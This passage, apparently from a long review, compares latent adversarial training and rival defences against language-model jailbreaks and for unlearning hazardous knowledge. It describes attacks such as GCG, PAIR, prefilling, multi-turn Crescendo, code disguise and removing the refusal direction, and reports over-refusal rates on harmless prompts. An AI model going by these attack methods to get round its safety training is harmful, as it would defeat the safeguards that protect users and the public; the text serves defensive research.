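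Circuit breakers, a method Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, are probably LAT's closest competitor. The method trains a model so that its activations on harmful content point in a direction unrelated to their original one. The model's output then becomes incoherent when it starts to write something harmful. Sheshadri and colleagues mentioned circuit breakers as concurrent work that they hoped to compare with LAT, but did not run the comparison.

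In tests by Assogba's group, circuit breakers generally did worse than every other defence, including LAT, because fluency fell almost to zero on every model except Llama-3.1-8B. But the group measured fluency on replies to harmful requests, where circuit breakers are meant to make a model incoherent. A model trained with LAT instead writes a polite refusal, which can get full marks for fluency. Fluency makes up a third of the usefulness score, so a good part of LAT's lead may come from this choice of requests. Measuring fluency on harmless requests would be fairer.

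The group also trained circuit breakers for longer than Zou and colleagues had, because its models seemed to need it. The longer training could have done additional harm. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) also compares circuit breakers with a variant of LAT in a case study.

The attacks described so far all put the harmful request in one message, although PAIR rewrites that message between attempts. Real users can build up to the request over several messages. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation, succeeded 54.2% of the time against a Llama-3-8B model with circuit breakers, whereas single-turn attacks in earlier tests had averaged 3.8%. This suggests that robustness to single-message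 attacks may not carry over to longer conversations, although the result isn't about LAT.

LAT may have the same difficulty, because its harmful training examples consist of one request and one reply. In a long conversation, the model's earlier answers become part of the prompt, and it may already have discussed the topic at length by the time the harmful question arrives. Of the six attacks on Llama-3, prefilling is the most similar to this, because it makes the model continue from text in which it has begun to comply, and it was the attack that succeeded most often after LAT. However, the perturbations may teach the model to recognise harmful content regardless of what came before it, and a long conversation would then help the attacker less.

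Some defences can make multi-turn jailbreaks much less successful. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of these attacks, reports a success rate on Llama-3.1-8B of 62.1% without an added defence, 24.0% with the defence NBF-LLM and 18.1% with X-Boundary. Testing LAT-trained models on the same benchmark would show how LAT compares.

### Nothing above 10 billion parameters

Sheshadri and colleagues list model size as a limitation, since every model they trained had fewer than 10 billion parameters. Assogba and colleagues later used newer models, but the largest had 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single good graphics card. The models behind commercial chatbots are generally much larger, and their developers put them through far more safety training before release.

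It isn't clear whether LAT would work better or worse on larger models. The number of search steps doesn't have to grow with the model, so LAT could still need only about nine times the compute of refusal training, which is a small part of the compute needed to build a large model. Larger models may also represent harmfulness more cleanly, which would give the adversary a better target. But a more capable model can understand requests disguised in more ways, such as in codes or obscure languages, so there are more ways to jailbreak it. It also has more abilities that LAT could damage, and the range of settings that worked at 8 billion parameters may not work at 80 billion.

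Developers have noticed LAT. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a survey of safety techniques, calls ordinary adversarial training the basic defence against jailbreaks and describes LAT as a more general method for robustness. But the survey doesn't test LAT, and none of the papers discussed here reports results for it in a deployed chatbot.

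## How do later methods choose the perturbation, and do they refuse fewer harmless requests?

Targeted LAT gives its adversary one harmful answer for each request. If the request is for help picking a lock, the adversary always searches for activations that make the model recite the same instructions. But a jailbroken model can also give those instructions as dialogue in a story, as comments in a computer program, or in Italian. *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that training against one kind of failure leaves a model exposed to the others.

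In their own tests, for example, targeted LAT cut the average harmfulness score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's replies under GCG from 49.9 to 6.9, on a scale from 0 to 100. Under CodeChameleon, an attack that disguises the request as a programming task, it only cut the score from 23.3 to 19.9.

Several groups have since changed how they build the perturbation, the prompts or the target text. Some also wanted to reduce over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request, such as how to kill a process on a computer, that resembles a harmful one.

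### Removing the direction that governs refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in activation space. They computed this direction by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average activations on harmful ones. Adding this refusal direction to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones.

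Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, used this direction to replace the adversary's search. Their method, ReFAT, removes the refusal direction from the activations of harmful requests during part of training, and trains the model to refuse anyway. If $\hat r$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, removal replaces an activation vector $h$ with

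$$h' = h - \hat r\,(\hat r^\top h).$$

The term in brackets measures how far $h$ extends along $\hat r$. If $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (5, 5)$, that distance is 7, and subtracting that component leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is perpendicular to $\hat r$. ReFAT needs no perturbation budget, because the activation determines the size of the change. It recomputes the direction every four training steps, from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, because training changes the activations.

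The argument for this shortcut is that real jailbreaks seem to do much the same thing. Yu's group collected successful prompts from four attacks, including GCG and PAIR. All four attacks shifted the activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When the group reset the activations along that direction to their usual value for harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working. This is good evidence because the group tested the effect of undoing the shift, rather than only observing that it occurs.

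The group's other claim, that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst possible perturbation, has weaker support. They compared the refusal direction with 99 random vectors of the same length, and directions from the last few layers ranked close to the most damaging. But random vectors are such weak attacks that beating them is easy. Perturbations found by PGD would have been a much harder test.

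ReFAT needs much less compute than LAT, though. By the group's count, a weight update takes an average of 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, compared with 11 of each for LAT. On Llama-3-8B, neither method was better against every attack. GCG succeeded 13.3% of the time against ReFAT and 9.1% against the LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released, while PAIR succeeded 11.5% of the time against ReFAT and 20.7% against LAT. The largest difference was for an attack that removes the refusal direction from the running model, which succeeded 10.4% of the time against ReFAT and 45.0% against LAT. However, ReFAT trains on exactly that attack, and only someone with access to the model's internals can carry it out.

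Some GCG prompts still succeeded against the ReFAT model by making it answer in Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues suspect that their refusal direction, computed from ordinary English instructions, doesn't fully cover these cases, and they recommend more varied prompts.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, focused more on where in the reply a model refuses. Safety training mostly affects the first few words, so a model that gets through them without refusing often goes on to give the harmful answer. Their method, Deep-Refusal, removes the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens. It selects each layer with one probability, then each token within a selected layer with another. If both probabilities were one half, it would remove the direction from a quarter of all layer and token positions on average. The edits cover both the prompt and the reply,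 whereas targeted LAT perturbs only the prompt.

Deep-Refusal also trains the model to refuse after it has produced 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, which is the situation a prefilling attack creates. Xie and colleagues report that the whole method reduced attack success by about 95% across four model families and six attacks.

Unlike Yu's group, Xie and colleagues calculate the refusal direction once, before training, because they found updated directions unstable. If the model learns to represent refusal along a different direction, removing the original one would do little, but they found the fixed direction good enough in practice.

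A third method, LATPC, removes only part of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* describes how it measures that difference for many pairs of prompts and selects the individual activations where it varies least. The rationale is that a stable difference is more likely to matter for safety, but a difference can also be stable because it is tiny. For example, if one activation is always about 0.01 higher for harmful prompts and another is between 1 and 3 higher, LATPC would select the first because its variance is much lower, even though removing a difference of 0.01 changes almost nothing.

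LATPC addresses over-refusal separately, by editing activations while the finished model runs. At each layer, a simple classifier estimates whether a request is harmless but suspicious-looking. If the estimate exceeds a low threshold, LATPC moves the activations towards those of ordinary harmless requests, just far enough to bring the estimate back to the threshold. The classifier learned to distinguish suspicious-looking harmless requests from ordinary ones, but not from harmful ones, so a harmful request might also trigger this correction. That could weaken the refusal that training had strengthened.

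### Finding more prompts for the same answer

Methods that remove a direction don't need a fixed harmful answer, but they still train the model on the same plain requests. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) argues that the lack of variety in the prompts is the bigger problem. A model may resist an elaborate GCG attack but still answer a harmful request phrased in the past tense.

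Distributional adversarial training (DAT), the method from Hu's group, starts with a harmful answer and uses LLaDA, a diffusion language model, to generate prompts that might produce it. Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion model can fill in missing text anywhere, including a missing prompt before a given answer. Hu's group generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour and kept the 16 that worked best against the model they were defending, which gave 1,600 training prompts.

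DAT then adds an adversary that perturbs only the token embeddings. It is therefore embedding-space adversarial training, although Chen and colleagues call it latent. The perturbations have no maximum length and are limited only by the number of search steps.

The prompts' effectiveness mattered more than their number. When Hu's group trained the model on the 16 least effective prompts for each behaviour, it resisted 39% of attacks that used newly generated prompts of this kind. Training on just one effective prompt per behaviour raised this to 46%, and training on the 16 most effective raised it to 78%.

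On Llama-3-8B, these generated prompts succeeded for 94% of harmful behaviours against LAT and 32% against DAT. DAT had an advantage in this test because it trains on prompts made in the same way. The two methods differed much less on the other four attacks. For example, GCG succeeded for 9% of behaviours against LAT and 8% against DAT, and PAIR succeeded for 15% against LAT and 8% against DAT.

A model trained on the generated prompts without the adversary resisted new generated prompts better than DAT did. But best-of-N, an attack that tries many random variations of a request, succeeded against this model 88% of the time and never succeeded against DAT or LAT. So the perturbations and the varied prompts seem to protect against different attacks.

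### Sixty-six statements about personality

Latent personality alignment (LPA) removes harmful requests from the training data altogether. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) instead used 66 short statements from psychological questionnaires, such as "I insult people". The adversary perturbs the activations to make the model agree with each statement, and the model learns to disagree despite the perturbation. This is still targeted LAT, but the target is a sentence of agreement rather than, for example, instructions for making a bomb.

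On Qwen3-8B, LPA brought the success rates of direct harmful requests and five jailbreak methods close to zero within 30 training steps. It was less effective on Mistral-7B, which has much weaker safety training. Eight steps cut GCG's success rate from 78% to 3%, but cut that of direct harmful requests only from 79% to 33%. Merzouk and colleagues had tuned the settings on Qwen3-8B and didn't adjust them for Mistral.

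Training a model to disagree with statements like "I hold a grudge" surprisingly also makes it refuse to explain how to synthesise a drug. The group hypothesises that a model represents good character and avoidance of harm in related ways, but their control experiments only partly support this. A model trained with swapped labels, so that it agreed with the bad traits and disagreed with the good ones, could still reach a 5% success rate on direct harmful requests, as could a model trained on traits unrelated to safety. However, these versions lost general ability. At the same level of safety, the standard version scored at least 19% higher on a short form of the MMLU knowledge test.

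An earlier version of the work, *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026), found a clearer effect of the labels. With the labels swapped, an attack similar to PAIR succeeded against Llama-3-8B 38% of the time, compared with 26% for the original model. The two versions used different models and different statements, and the earlier one included 45 positive traits and only 21 negative ones. The difference in results is still unexplained, so the reason for LPA's low attack success rates is less well established than the rates themselves.

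### Target-free LAT searches for many perturbations at once

The perturbations above either push the model towards a fixed text or remove a direction calculated in advance. Chen and colleagues wanted perturbations that cause many kinds of harmful behaviour without anyone specifying the behaviours. Their October 2026 method searches for a set of directions together and rewards the set for being both powerful and varied.

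Each round starts with 64 random vectors $v_1, \dots, v_{64}$ of length 1. The program runs each prompt in a batch of eight harmful prompts with each vector, adding the vector, multiplied by a fixed strength $\lambda$, to the activations of every token at layer 10. It then measures how much the activations at layer 20 differ from those in an ordinary run. The choice of layers is based on earlier findings that shallower layers mostly represent meaning while deeper ones determine how the model will respond, so a change at layer 20 is used as a proxy for a change in behaviour.

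For each vector $v_k$, the program averages the change over the eight prompts, which gives the average shift $c_k$. Averaging favours vectors that have a consistent effect. If a vector moves one prompt's activations by 5 units and another's by 5 units in the opposite direction, the average is zero. The average shifts form the columns of a matrix $C = [c_1, \dots, c_{64}]$, and the search adjusts the vectors to maximise its nuclear norm:

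$$\max_{v_1,\dots,v_{64}} \|C\|_* = \max_{v_1,\dots,v_{64}} \sum_i \sigma_i, \qquad \|v_k\| = 1.$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $C$. They measure how far its columns, taken together, extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If all the columns point the same way, only one singular value is above zero.

| Two average shifts | Singular values | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
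| Both of length 10, same direction | 14.1 and 0 | 14.1 |
| Both of length 10, 60 degrees apart | 12.2 and 7.1 | 19.3 |
| Both of length 10, at right angles | 10 and 10 | 20.0 |
| Both of length 10, opposite directions | 14.1 and 0 | 14.1 |
| Lengths 20 and 10, same direction | 22.4 and 0 | 22.4 |

The nuclear norm rises as the angle between two shifts grows to 90 degrees, which discourages the search from finding the same failure 64 times. But two opposite shifts have the same norm as two identical ones, although a model would probably behave very differently under opposite shifts. Making the shifts stronger also raises the norm, which can make up for a lack of variety, as the last row shows.

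This objective has no term for harm. The search optimizes only for large, consistent and varied changes, and the method relies on these changes to produce harmful behaviour. This is plausible because the search starts from prompts that the model refuses, and a large change to a refusal will often be something other than a refusal, though it could also be gibberish.

Chen and colleagues therefore checked the outputs during a ten-step search. They measured variety in the activations by the effective rank, which is the square of the sum of the singular values divided by the sum of their squares. In the table above it is 1 for parallel shifts and 2 for equal shifts at right angles, and with 64 vectors it can reach 64. The random starting vectors had an effective rank of 55.4, but only 17% of the outputs were harmful. After one step the effective rank had dropped to 22.1. By the end it had risen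 to 42.3, and 67% of the outputs were harmful. Varied activations are therefore not enough to produce varied misbehaviour, since the random vectors varied most and caused little misbehaviour.

The researchers measured variety in the text itself by sorting the outputs for each prompt by meaning and calculating the entropy of the resulting clusters, which is higher when the outputs are spread over more meanings. Among harmful outputs, entropy rose from 0.07 to 0.70. If they used natural logarithms, 0.70 is about the entropy of two equally common meanings, which is fairly low for 64 directions. The examples are more impressive, with one direction tending to produce code, another role-play, and others foreign languages or plain compliance.

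In the outer step, the model learns to refuse harmful prompts under all the directions. On harmless prompts, Chen's group uses the KL version of the benign loss but, unlike in targeted LAT, calculates it with the perturbation in place. If only harmful requests were perturbed, a model could learn to refuse in response to the perturbation itself. Perturbing harmless prompts too removes that shortcut, which might reduce over-refusal, although the group didn't test this separately.

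The searches for all 64 directions run in parallel, so they take about as long as targeted LAT's search for one perturbation (roughly 0.8 seconds), but they need about 64 times as much memory for activations. The strength $\lambda$ also needs tuning. The best value for Qwen was 15, and larger values made the model refuse more harmless requests. The group used 1.5 for Llama and Mistral.

### Do 64 directions work because they are diverse?

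Chen's group tested whether variety in the perturbations explains the results by training Qwen2.5-7B in four ways: with no perturbation, with a single targeted one (targeted LAT), with a set of 512 directions, and with the 64 most dissimilar directions from that set. Refusal training without perturbations reached the lowest training loss but produced the least robust model. Targeted LAT produced a more robust one, and both sets of directions improved robustness further. The 64 directions matched all 512 on how harmful the model's replies were and how reliably it refused under the full set of perturbations.

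The group concludes that the variety of the directions matters, not their number. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't show it, because it didn't test 64 randomly chosen directions or the 64 most similar ones. In a separate test, the group varied the number of directions from 16 to 512 without selecting for dissimilarity, and robustness improved little beyond 64. So perhaps any 64 directions from such a search would have matched the full set.

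### How the methods compare on three models

Chen and colleagues compared their method with targeted LAT, ReFAT, Deep-Refusal and DAT on three open chat models. They used seven attacks, including GCG, translation into other languages and CodeChameleon, and scored the replies with StrongREJECT. The table shows average harmfulness from 0 to 100, with each attack weighted equally in the seven-attack averages.

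| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, seven attacks | Qwen2.5-7B, code attack | Llama-3-8B, seven attacks | Llama-3-8B, code attack | Mistral-7B, seven attacks | Mistral-7B, code attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.4 | 23.3 | 15.7 | 22.3 | 50.8 | 25.9 |
| Targeted LAT | 10.2 | 19.9 | 6.6 | 19.2 | 12.7 | 22.8 |
| ReFAT | 8.9 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 18.7 | 12.1 | 22.3 |
| Deep-Refusal | 9.0 | 20.2 | 6.7 | 19.1 | 11.9 | 22.0 |
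| DAT | 8.7 | 19.4 | 6.3 | 19.0 | 10.9 | 21.4 |
| Target-free LAT | 4.1 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 8.3 | 5.3 | 8.9 |

Target-free LAT has the lowest average score on every model, and the difference is clearest on the code attack. Target-free LAT reduced that attack's score by 63% to 73%, while no other method reduced it by more than about a fifth. This fits the group's explanation, since some of the learned directions made the models write harmful code during training.

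On Llama-3-8B, most of the advantage comes from that one attack. Without it, the average is 3.5 for Target-free LAT, 4.2 for DAT and 4.5 for targeted LAT. Targeted LAT was slightly better against an attack that uses a few invented examples (6.8 versus 7.5). The table has no error bars, so differences this small could be due to chance.

The group also trained all the competing models itself, with the same adapter settings for each method. That makes the comparison consistent but doesn't ensure that each method performed as well as it could. LAT is especially sensitive to its settings, and the inventors of a new method usually tune it more than the methods they compare it with.

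Chen and colleagues point out that methods that add a vector to the activations, including their own, explore only straight lines near the states that ordinary prompts produce. A long role-play may lead the model to a state that no such line reaches, and adding more directions wouldn't necessarily help.

### Harmless requests that the models refuse

The same comparison includes OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The figures are the percentages refused.

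| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.58 | 9.97 | 1.21 |
| Targeted LAT | 21.51 | 38.44 | 4.67 |
| ReFAT | 16.72 | 29.87 | 3.63 |
| Deep-Refusal | 18.09 | 32.33 | 3.92 |
| DAT | 15.35 | 27.43 | 3.33 |
| Target-free LAT | 12.48 | 19.52 | 4.15 |

Taken at face value, the results show that Target-free LAT refuses fewer harmless requests than targeted LAT on all three models. Its refusal rate on these requests is the lowest of any defence on Qwen and Llama, but on Mistral only targeted LAT has a higher rate. It still refuses about twice as many as the original model on Qwen and Llama, and more than three times as many on Mistral.

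However, each of the other four methods multiplies the original refusal rate by the same factor on Qwen, Llama and Mistral: about 3.86 for Targeted LAT, 3.00 for ReFAT, 3.24 for Deep-Refusal and 2.75 for DAT. Before rounding, these factors reproduce all twelve figures to two decimal places. Separate measurements on three different models would hardly ever agree so exactly, and target-free LAT's own factors vary as one would expect (2.24, 1.96 and 3.43). Perhaps the group measured these four methods on one model and scaled the results for the other two, or made a mistake in compiling the table. Either way, the table provides evidence about the competing methods on one model at most.

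Target-free LAT also trained on 1,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, the same collection as the test prompts, though the two sets don't overlap. If the other methods didn't train on those prompts, some of the difference comes from the data and not from how the method chooses its perturbations.

Other groups' results mostly confirm that targeted LAT causes over-refusal, but differ on how much. Merzouk and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on a harder selection of 1,000 harmless OR-Bench prompts. It refused 53% before any further training, 66% after LPA and 99% after LAT, so after LAT it hardly distinguished harmless requests from harmful ones. LPA looks much better in this test, but in the earlier version of the work, Le and colleagues reported nearly equal rates of 97.3% for LPA and 99.6% for LAT. The July version trains only on negative statements by default, which may have reduced LPA's over-refusal.

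XSTest, another set of harmless but risky-sounding requests, gives conflicting results for what appears to be the same LAT model. Yu and colleagues found that the original Llama-3-8B answered 97.2% of them, the LAT version 98.0% and ReFAT 97.6%. Hu and colleagues found 66.0% for the original, 44.4% for LAT and 46.4% for DAT. Their scores for the original model alone differ by 31 percentage points, so the two groups can't have been measuring the same thing. Yu's group used graders built to judge whether a reply is safe, and these may have counted some refusals as answers. The ReFAT model had also been trained on 150 other XSTest examples.

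In Hu's measurements, DAT hardly reduced over-refusal compared with LAT when each ran at a single setting. But a developer can reduce refusals with any of these methods by weakening the adversary or giving more weight to the benign loss, though this usually makes the model less robust. It is therefore more useful to compare methods after adjusting them to answer the same share of harmless requests. Hu's group varied both settings for DAT and found that even when it answered almost as many harmless requests as the original model, it resisted generated prompts about as well as earlier forms of adversarial training did at their usual, more cautious settings. That test used the attack that suits DAT best and didn't include targeted LAT.

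## Does it remove hazardous knowledge?

A model that refuses to discuss dangerous virology still contains the knowledge, and anyone who downloads its weights can train the refusal away. The goal of unlearning is a model that couldn't give the answers even if it didn't refuse. Sheshadri and colleagues added LAT to two methods for unlearning hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, and to one for unlearning the Harry Potter books.

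### Scoring what a model has forgotten

The usual test is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Li and colleagues published in 2024. Its questions cover knowledge that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. One biology question is which viral vector carries genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, knowledge that is also useful in gene therapy. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

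WMDP also includes collections of documents on the same subjects, called forget sets, for developers to use in unlearning. The test uses multiple-choice questions, so a low score requires the forgetting to carry over from the documents to the questions.

A model that could no longer understand the questions would also score about 25% on WMDP, so researchers also test whether the model keeps its other abilities. Sheshadri's group used MMLU and AGIEval, a collection of questions from exams written for people. The ideal result is 25% on WMDP and unchanged scores on MMLU and AGIEval.

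### Gradient ascent and RMU

Gradient ascent (GA) reverses ordinary training by moving the weights up the gradient of the loss on the forget set, which makes that text less likely. Sheshadri's group used a bounded version with the same away term as in refusal training, $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the next token of a hazardous document. They combined it with ordinary training on a retain set of Wikipedia text.

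Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced along with WMDP, works on activations in the middle of the network. Before training, the program picks a random vector $u$ of length 1 and keeps it fixed. Training then pushes the activations of every forget-set token at one layer towards $c\,u$, where $c$ is a constant, and holds the activations of retain-set tokens where they were:

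$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t \in \text{forget}} \|M(t) - c\,u\|^2 \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{L}\sum_{t \in \text{retain}} \|M(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\|^2.$$

Here $M(t)$ is the activation vector for token $t$ at the chosen layer, $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ is the same vector in the original model, and $L$ is the number of tokens. If the first term reached zero, the later layers would receive the same vector for the name of a virus as for a comma, so the vectors would carry no information about the text's content.

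The group used $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1200$, as Li and colleagues had. With these values, a retain-set activation that drifts by 0.19 adds as much to the loss as a forget-set activation that misses its target by 6.5, so RMU puts heavy weight on preserving other knowledge.

### The adversary restores the knowledge

In both LAT versions, the adversary looks for a perturbation that makes the model good at predicting the hazardous text again. For a document with tokens $t_1, t_2, \dots$, it minimises

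$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\sum_j \log P_\delta(t_j \mid t_{<j}),$$

where $t_{<j}$ stands for all the tokens before $t_j$. This is the ordinary training loss on the forget set, with the perturbation $\delta$ in place. The attack has no away term, because there is no refusal or other preferred text to push the model away from.

For GA-LAT, the weight update then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}} = -\sum_j \log\big(1 - P_\delta(t_j \mid t_{<j})\big) \;+\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}},$$

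with the perturbation present in the first term and absent from the second. As in refusal training, the away term pushes hardest on likely tokens, so a perturbation that raises a hazardous token's probability from 0.02 to 0.6 makes the push 30 times as strong.

RMU-LAT keeps the RMU loss but computes the forget-set activations under the perturbation. The adversary optimizes the perturbation using the text that the model predicts, while the weight update only moves the activations at one middle layer.

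The perturbation worked best immediately before the layer at which RMU matches activations to the random vector. The paper's formula instead adds $\delta$ directly to $M(t)$, as if the adversary acted at the matching layer. That would only shift the target, since the loss would be smallest when $M(t)$ equals $c\,u - \delta$. With the perturbation one layer earlier, the matching layer must map a neighbourhood of inputs to the same random vector, which seems closer to what a developer would want.

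Moving the adversary back another layer required a smaller perturbation budget. With a larger budget, RMU failed to unlearn at all. The group doesn't explain why, but the extra layer may amplify the perturbation.

### Results on Zephyr-7B

Sheshadri's group tested all four combinations on Zephyr-7B-Beta, the same model that wrote the harmful answers for their jailbreak experiments. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, averaged over three training runs for each unlearned model.

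| Model | MMLU | AGIEval | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.9 | 39.5 | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| GA | 48.0 | 30.2 | 37.4 | 30.1 |
| GA-LAT | 56.6 | 32.1 | 26.9 | 29.6 |
| RMU | 59.2 | 35.8 | 31.9 | 28.4 |
| RMU-LAT | 58.0 | 33.7 | 25.0 | 24.4 |

RMU-LAT reduced both WMDP scores to chance. With 1,000 questions, a score of 24.4% is well within the noise around the 25% expected from guessing. RMU alone left the model 6.9 points above chance on biology, compared with 37.5 for the original model. RMU-LAT scored 1.2 points lower than RMU on MMLU and 2.1 lower on AGIEval. It scored 1.9 and 5.8 points lower than the original model, and most of the AGIEval loss came from RMU itself.

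Gradient ascent damaged the model badly. Adding LAT removed more of the hazardous knowledge while preserving more general ability, and raised the MMLU score by 8.6 points. That gain is odd because LAT usually reduces general ability somewhat. The paper mentions extra batches of ordinary instruction-following examples when it describes gradient ascent with LAT, but doesn't make clear whether plain gradient ascent used them too. If it didn't, those batches could account for some of the difference.

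The paper also claims that GA-LAT beat GA "by a large margin under all evaluations". That is true of biology but not of cybersecurity, where the scores differ by half a point and the standard error for GA-LAT is 3.6 points.

### Forgetting Harry Potter

The Harry Potter experiment builds on a 2023 method by Eldan and Russinovich called Who's Harry Potter (WHP). They replaced names and other distinctive details in the books with generic ones, then trained Llama-2-7B-chat on the result. Sheshadri's group added a loss term that trains the model away from the original text and called this version WHP-C, for contrastive. In WHP-C-LAT, the adversary perturbs activations to make the original text likely again.

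GPT-4 read the model's continuation of each prompt and graded how familiar the model seemed with the books. It gave a 3 for an unmistakable detail from the series, a 2 for something typical of it, such as a wizard when the prompt hadn't mentioned one, and a 1 for what might be a lucky guess. The familiarity score is the average over all continuations, counting a 3 as 1, a 2 as 0.2, and any other grade as 0. If 2 of 100 continuations get a 3 and another 5 get a 2, the score is 3%.

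The group repeated the test with prompts in Spanish, with a plea from a user whose grandmother used to read the books aloud, and with prompts that included either a summary of the series or the first lines of Book 1. All figures are percentages.

| Model | MMLU | Basic test | Spanish | Plea | Summary | Opening lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.7 | 53.3 | 68.3 | 46.3 | 57.5 | 70.5 |
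| WHP | 46.3 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 7.1 | 3.7 |
| WHP-C | 45.6 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 6.6 | 11.6 | 3.2 |
| WHP-C-LAT | 43.9 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 2.8 |

WHP had already removed most of the familiarity without any adversary, so LAT could only reduce what was left, which it did fairly consistently. The largest improvement was on the test with a summary, where familiarity fell from 11.6% to 3.9%. With the opening lines in the prompt, the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

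The group said it wanted to improve unlearning without sacrificing performance on other topics, but adding LAT lowered the MMLU score by another 1.7 points. That is about 8% of the WHP-C model's margin over the 25% expected from guessing. A variant with whitened perturbations kept more general ability, but it also trained low-rank adapters, so the improvement may not be due to the whitening.

Familiarity also measures only what the model writes. A model could recognise Hogwarts and still write a story about an ordinary boarding school because its training rewarded that.

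### Two documents and twenty steps

Relearning is the recovery of unlearned knowledge after a little fine-tuning. Sheshadri's group trained the unlearned model repeatedly on two random documents from the forget set for 20 steps. They tested it after 5, 10 and 20 steps and reported the highest score.

Two documents can't contain the answers to 1,000 questions, so any broad recovery must draw on knowledge still in the weights. The gradient ascent model retained much of this knowledge, since its biology score rose from 37.4% to 63.0%, slightly above the original model's.

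The group reports that relearning closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned model and the original for methods without LAT, and 59.9% for methods with it. The group concludes that LAT makes models more resistant to relearning. The percentages are calculated correctly from the scores, but the results look different when measured in points regained.

| Method and subject | Before relearning | After relearning | Points regained | Share of gap closed |
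|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA, biology | 37.4 | 63.0 | 25.6 | 102% |
| GA-LAT, biology | 26.9 | 55.4 | 28.5 | 80% |
| GA, cybersecurity | 30.1 | 42.2 | 12.1 | 92% |
| GA-LAT, cybersecurity | 29.6 | 40.0 | 10.4 | 76% |
| RMU, biology | 31.9 | 50.3 | 18.4 | 60% |
| RMU-LAT, biology | 25.0 | 43.0 | 18.0 | 48% |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 28.4 | 35.0 | 6.6 | 45% |
| RMU-LAT, cybersecurity | 24.4 | 31.0 | 6.6 | 35% |

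On average, models regained 15.7 points without LAT and 15.9 with it. The LAT models regained a smaller percentage of the points they had lost because they had lost more. For RMU on cybersecurity, both versions regained 6.6 points, but the LAT version had lost 18.8 and the plain version 14.8.

LAT-trained models scored an average of 5.5 points lower than the others before the attack and 5.3 points lower after it, so the extra forgetting mostly remained after this attack. But the attack recovered about as much knowledge with LAT as without it. The differences between final scores are also uncertain. LAT-trained models scored lower in all four comparisons, but never by as much as two standard errors.

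Measuring relearning by points regained also has problems. The model trained with plain gradient ascent regained all the accuracy it had lost on biology, so its 25.6-point gain may understate how easily it relearns. RMU-LAT started at chance, and when two models both score at chance, a multiple-choice test can't show whether knowledge is harder to recover from one than from the other. Counting the training steps each model needs to reach a given score, say 45%, would better test the claim that LAT slows relearning.

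### Knowing nothing can score 46%

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) found that always picking the longest option gets 46% on WMDP's biology questions. A model with no relevant knowledge could therefore score far above the 25% expected from guessing if it had learned that the longest option is often correct.

RMU-LAT's score of 25.0%, exactly chance, may then mean that the model has lost the ability to process such questions at all, not just the knowledge to answer them. A model that lacked only the knowledge would probably do better, by noticing that one option is longer or more carefully qualified than the rest. RMU roughly trains for this broader loss when it replaces activations with a random vector.

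This also affects the relearning result. After relearning, RMU-LAT scored 43.0% on biology, still below the longest-option rule's score. Some of the 18 points it regained could reflect test-taking skill rather than biology knowledge. The same doubt applies to plain RMU, but less to GA-LAT, whose 55.4% is harder to reach by guessing.

O'Brien's group made two stricter versions of the test. One drops the questions that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone, leaving 868. The other has 1,076 questions and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, so the model can't compare the options.

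### RMU does better without LAT on Llama-3

Che and colleagues included RMU, with and without LAT, among the eight unlearning methods they tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained each method on 1,600 short passages from the biology forget set and up to 1,600 from Wikipedia. From eight checkpoints of each run, they chose the one with the best unlearning score:

$$S = \frac{(\text{drop in WMDP}) - (\text{drop in usefulness})}{\text{original WMDP} - 0.25}.$$

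Usefulness is a weighted average in which MT-Bench, a conversation test, counts for half, and MMLU and AGIEval count for a quarter each. The overall score is the drop in WMDP minus the drop in usefulness, divided by 0.45, so the original model scores 0 and a model that forgets everything hazardous and nothing else scores 1. For RMU-LAT, WMDP fell by 0.38 and usefulness by 0.05, so its overall score is $(0.38 - 0.05) / 0.45 = 0.73$.

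The table gives WMDP biology scores in percent before any attack, after the most successful prompt attack, and after the most successful tampering attack (one that changes activations or weights).

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
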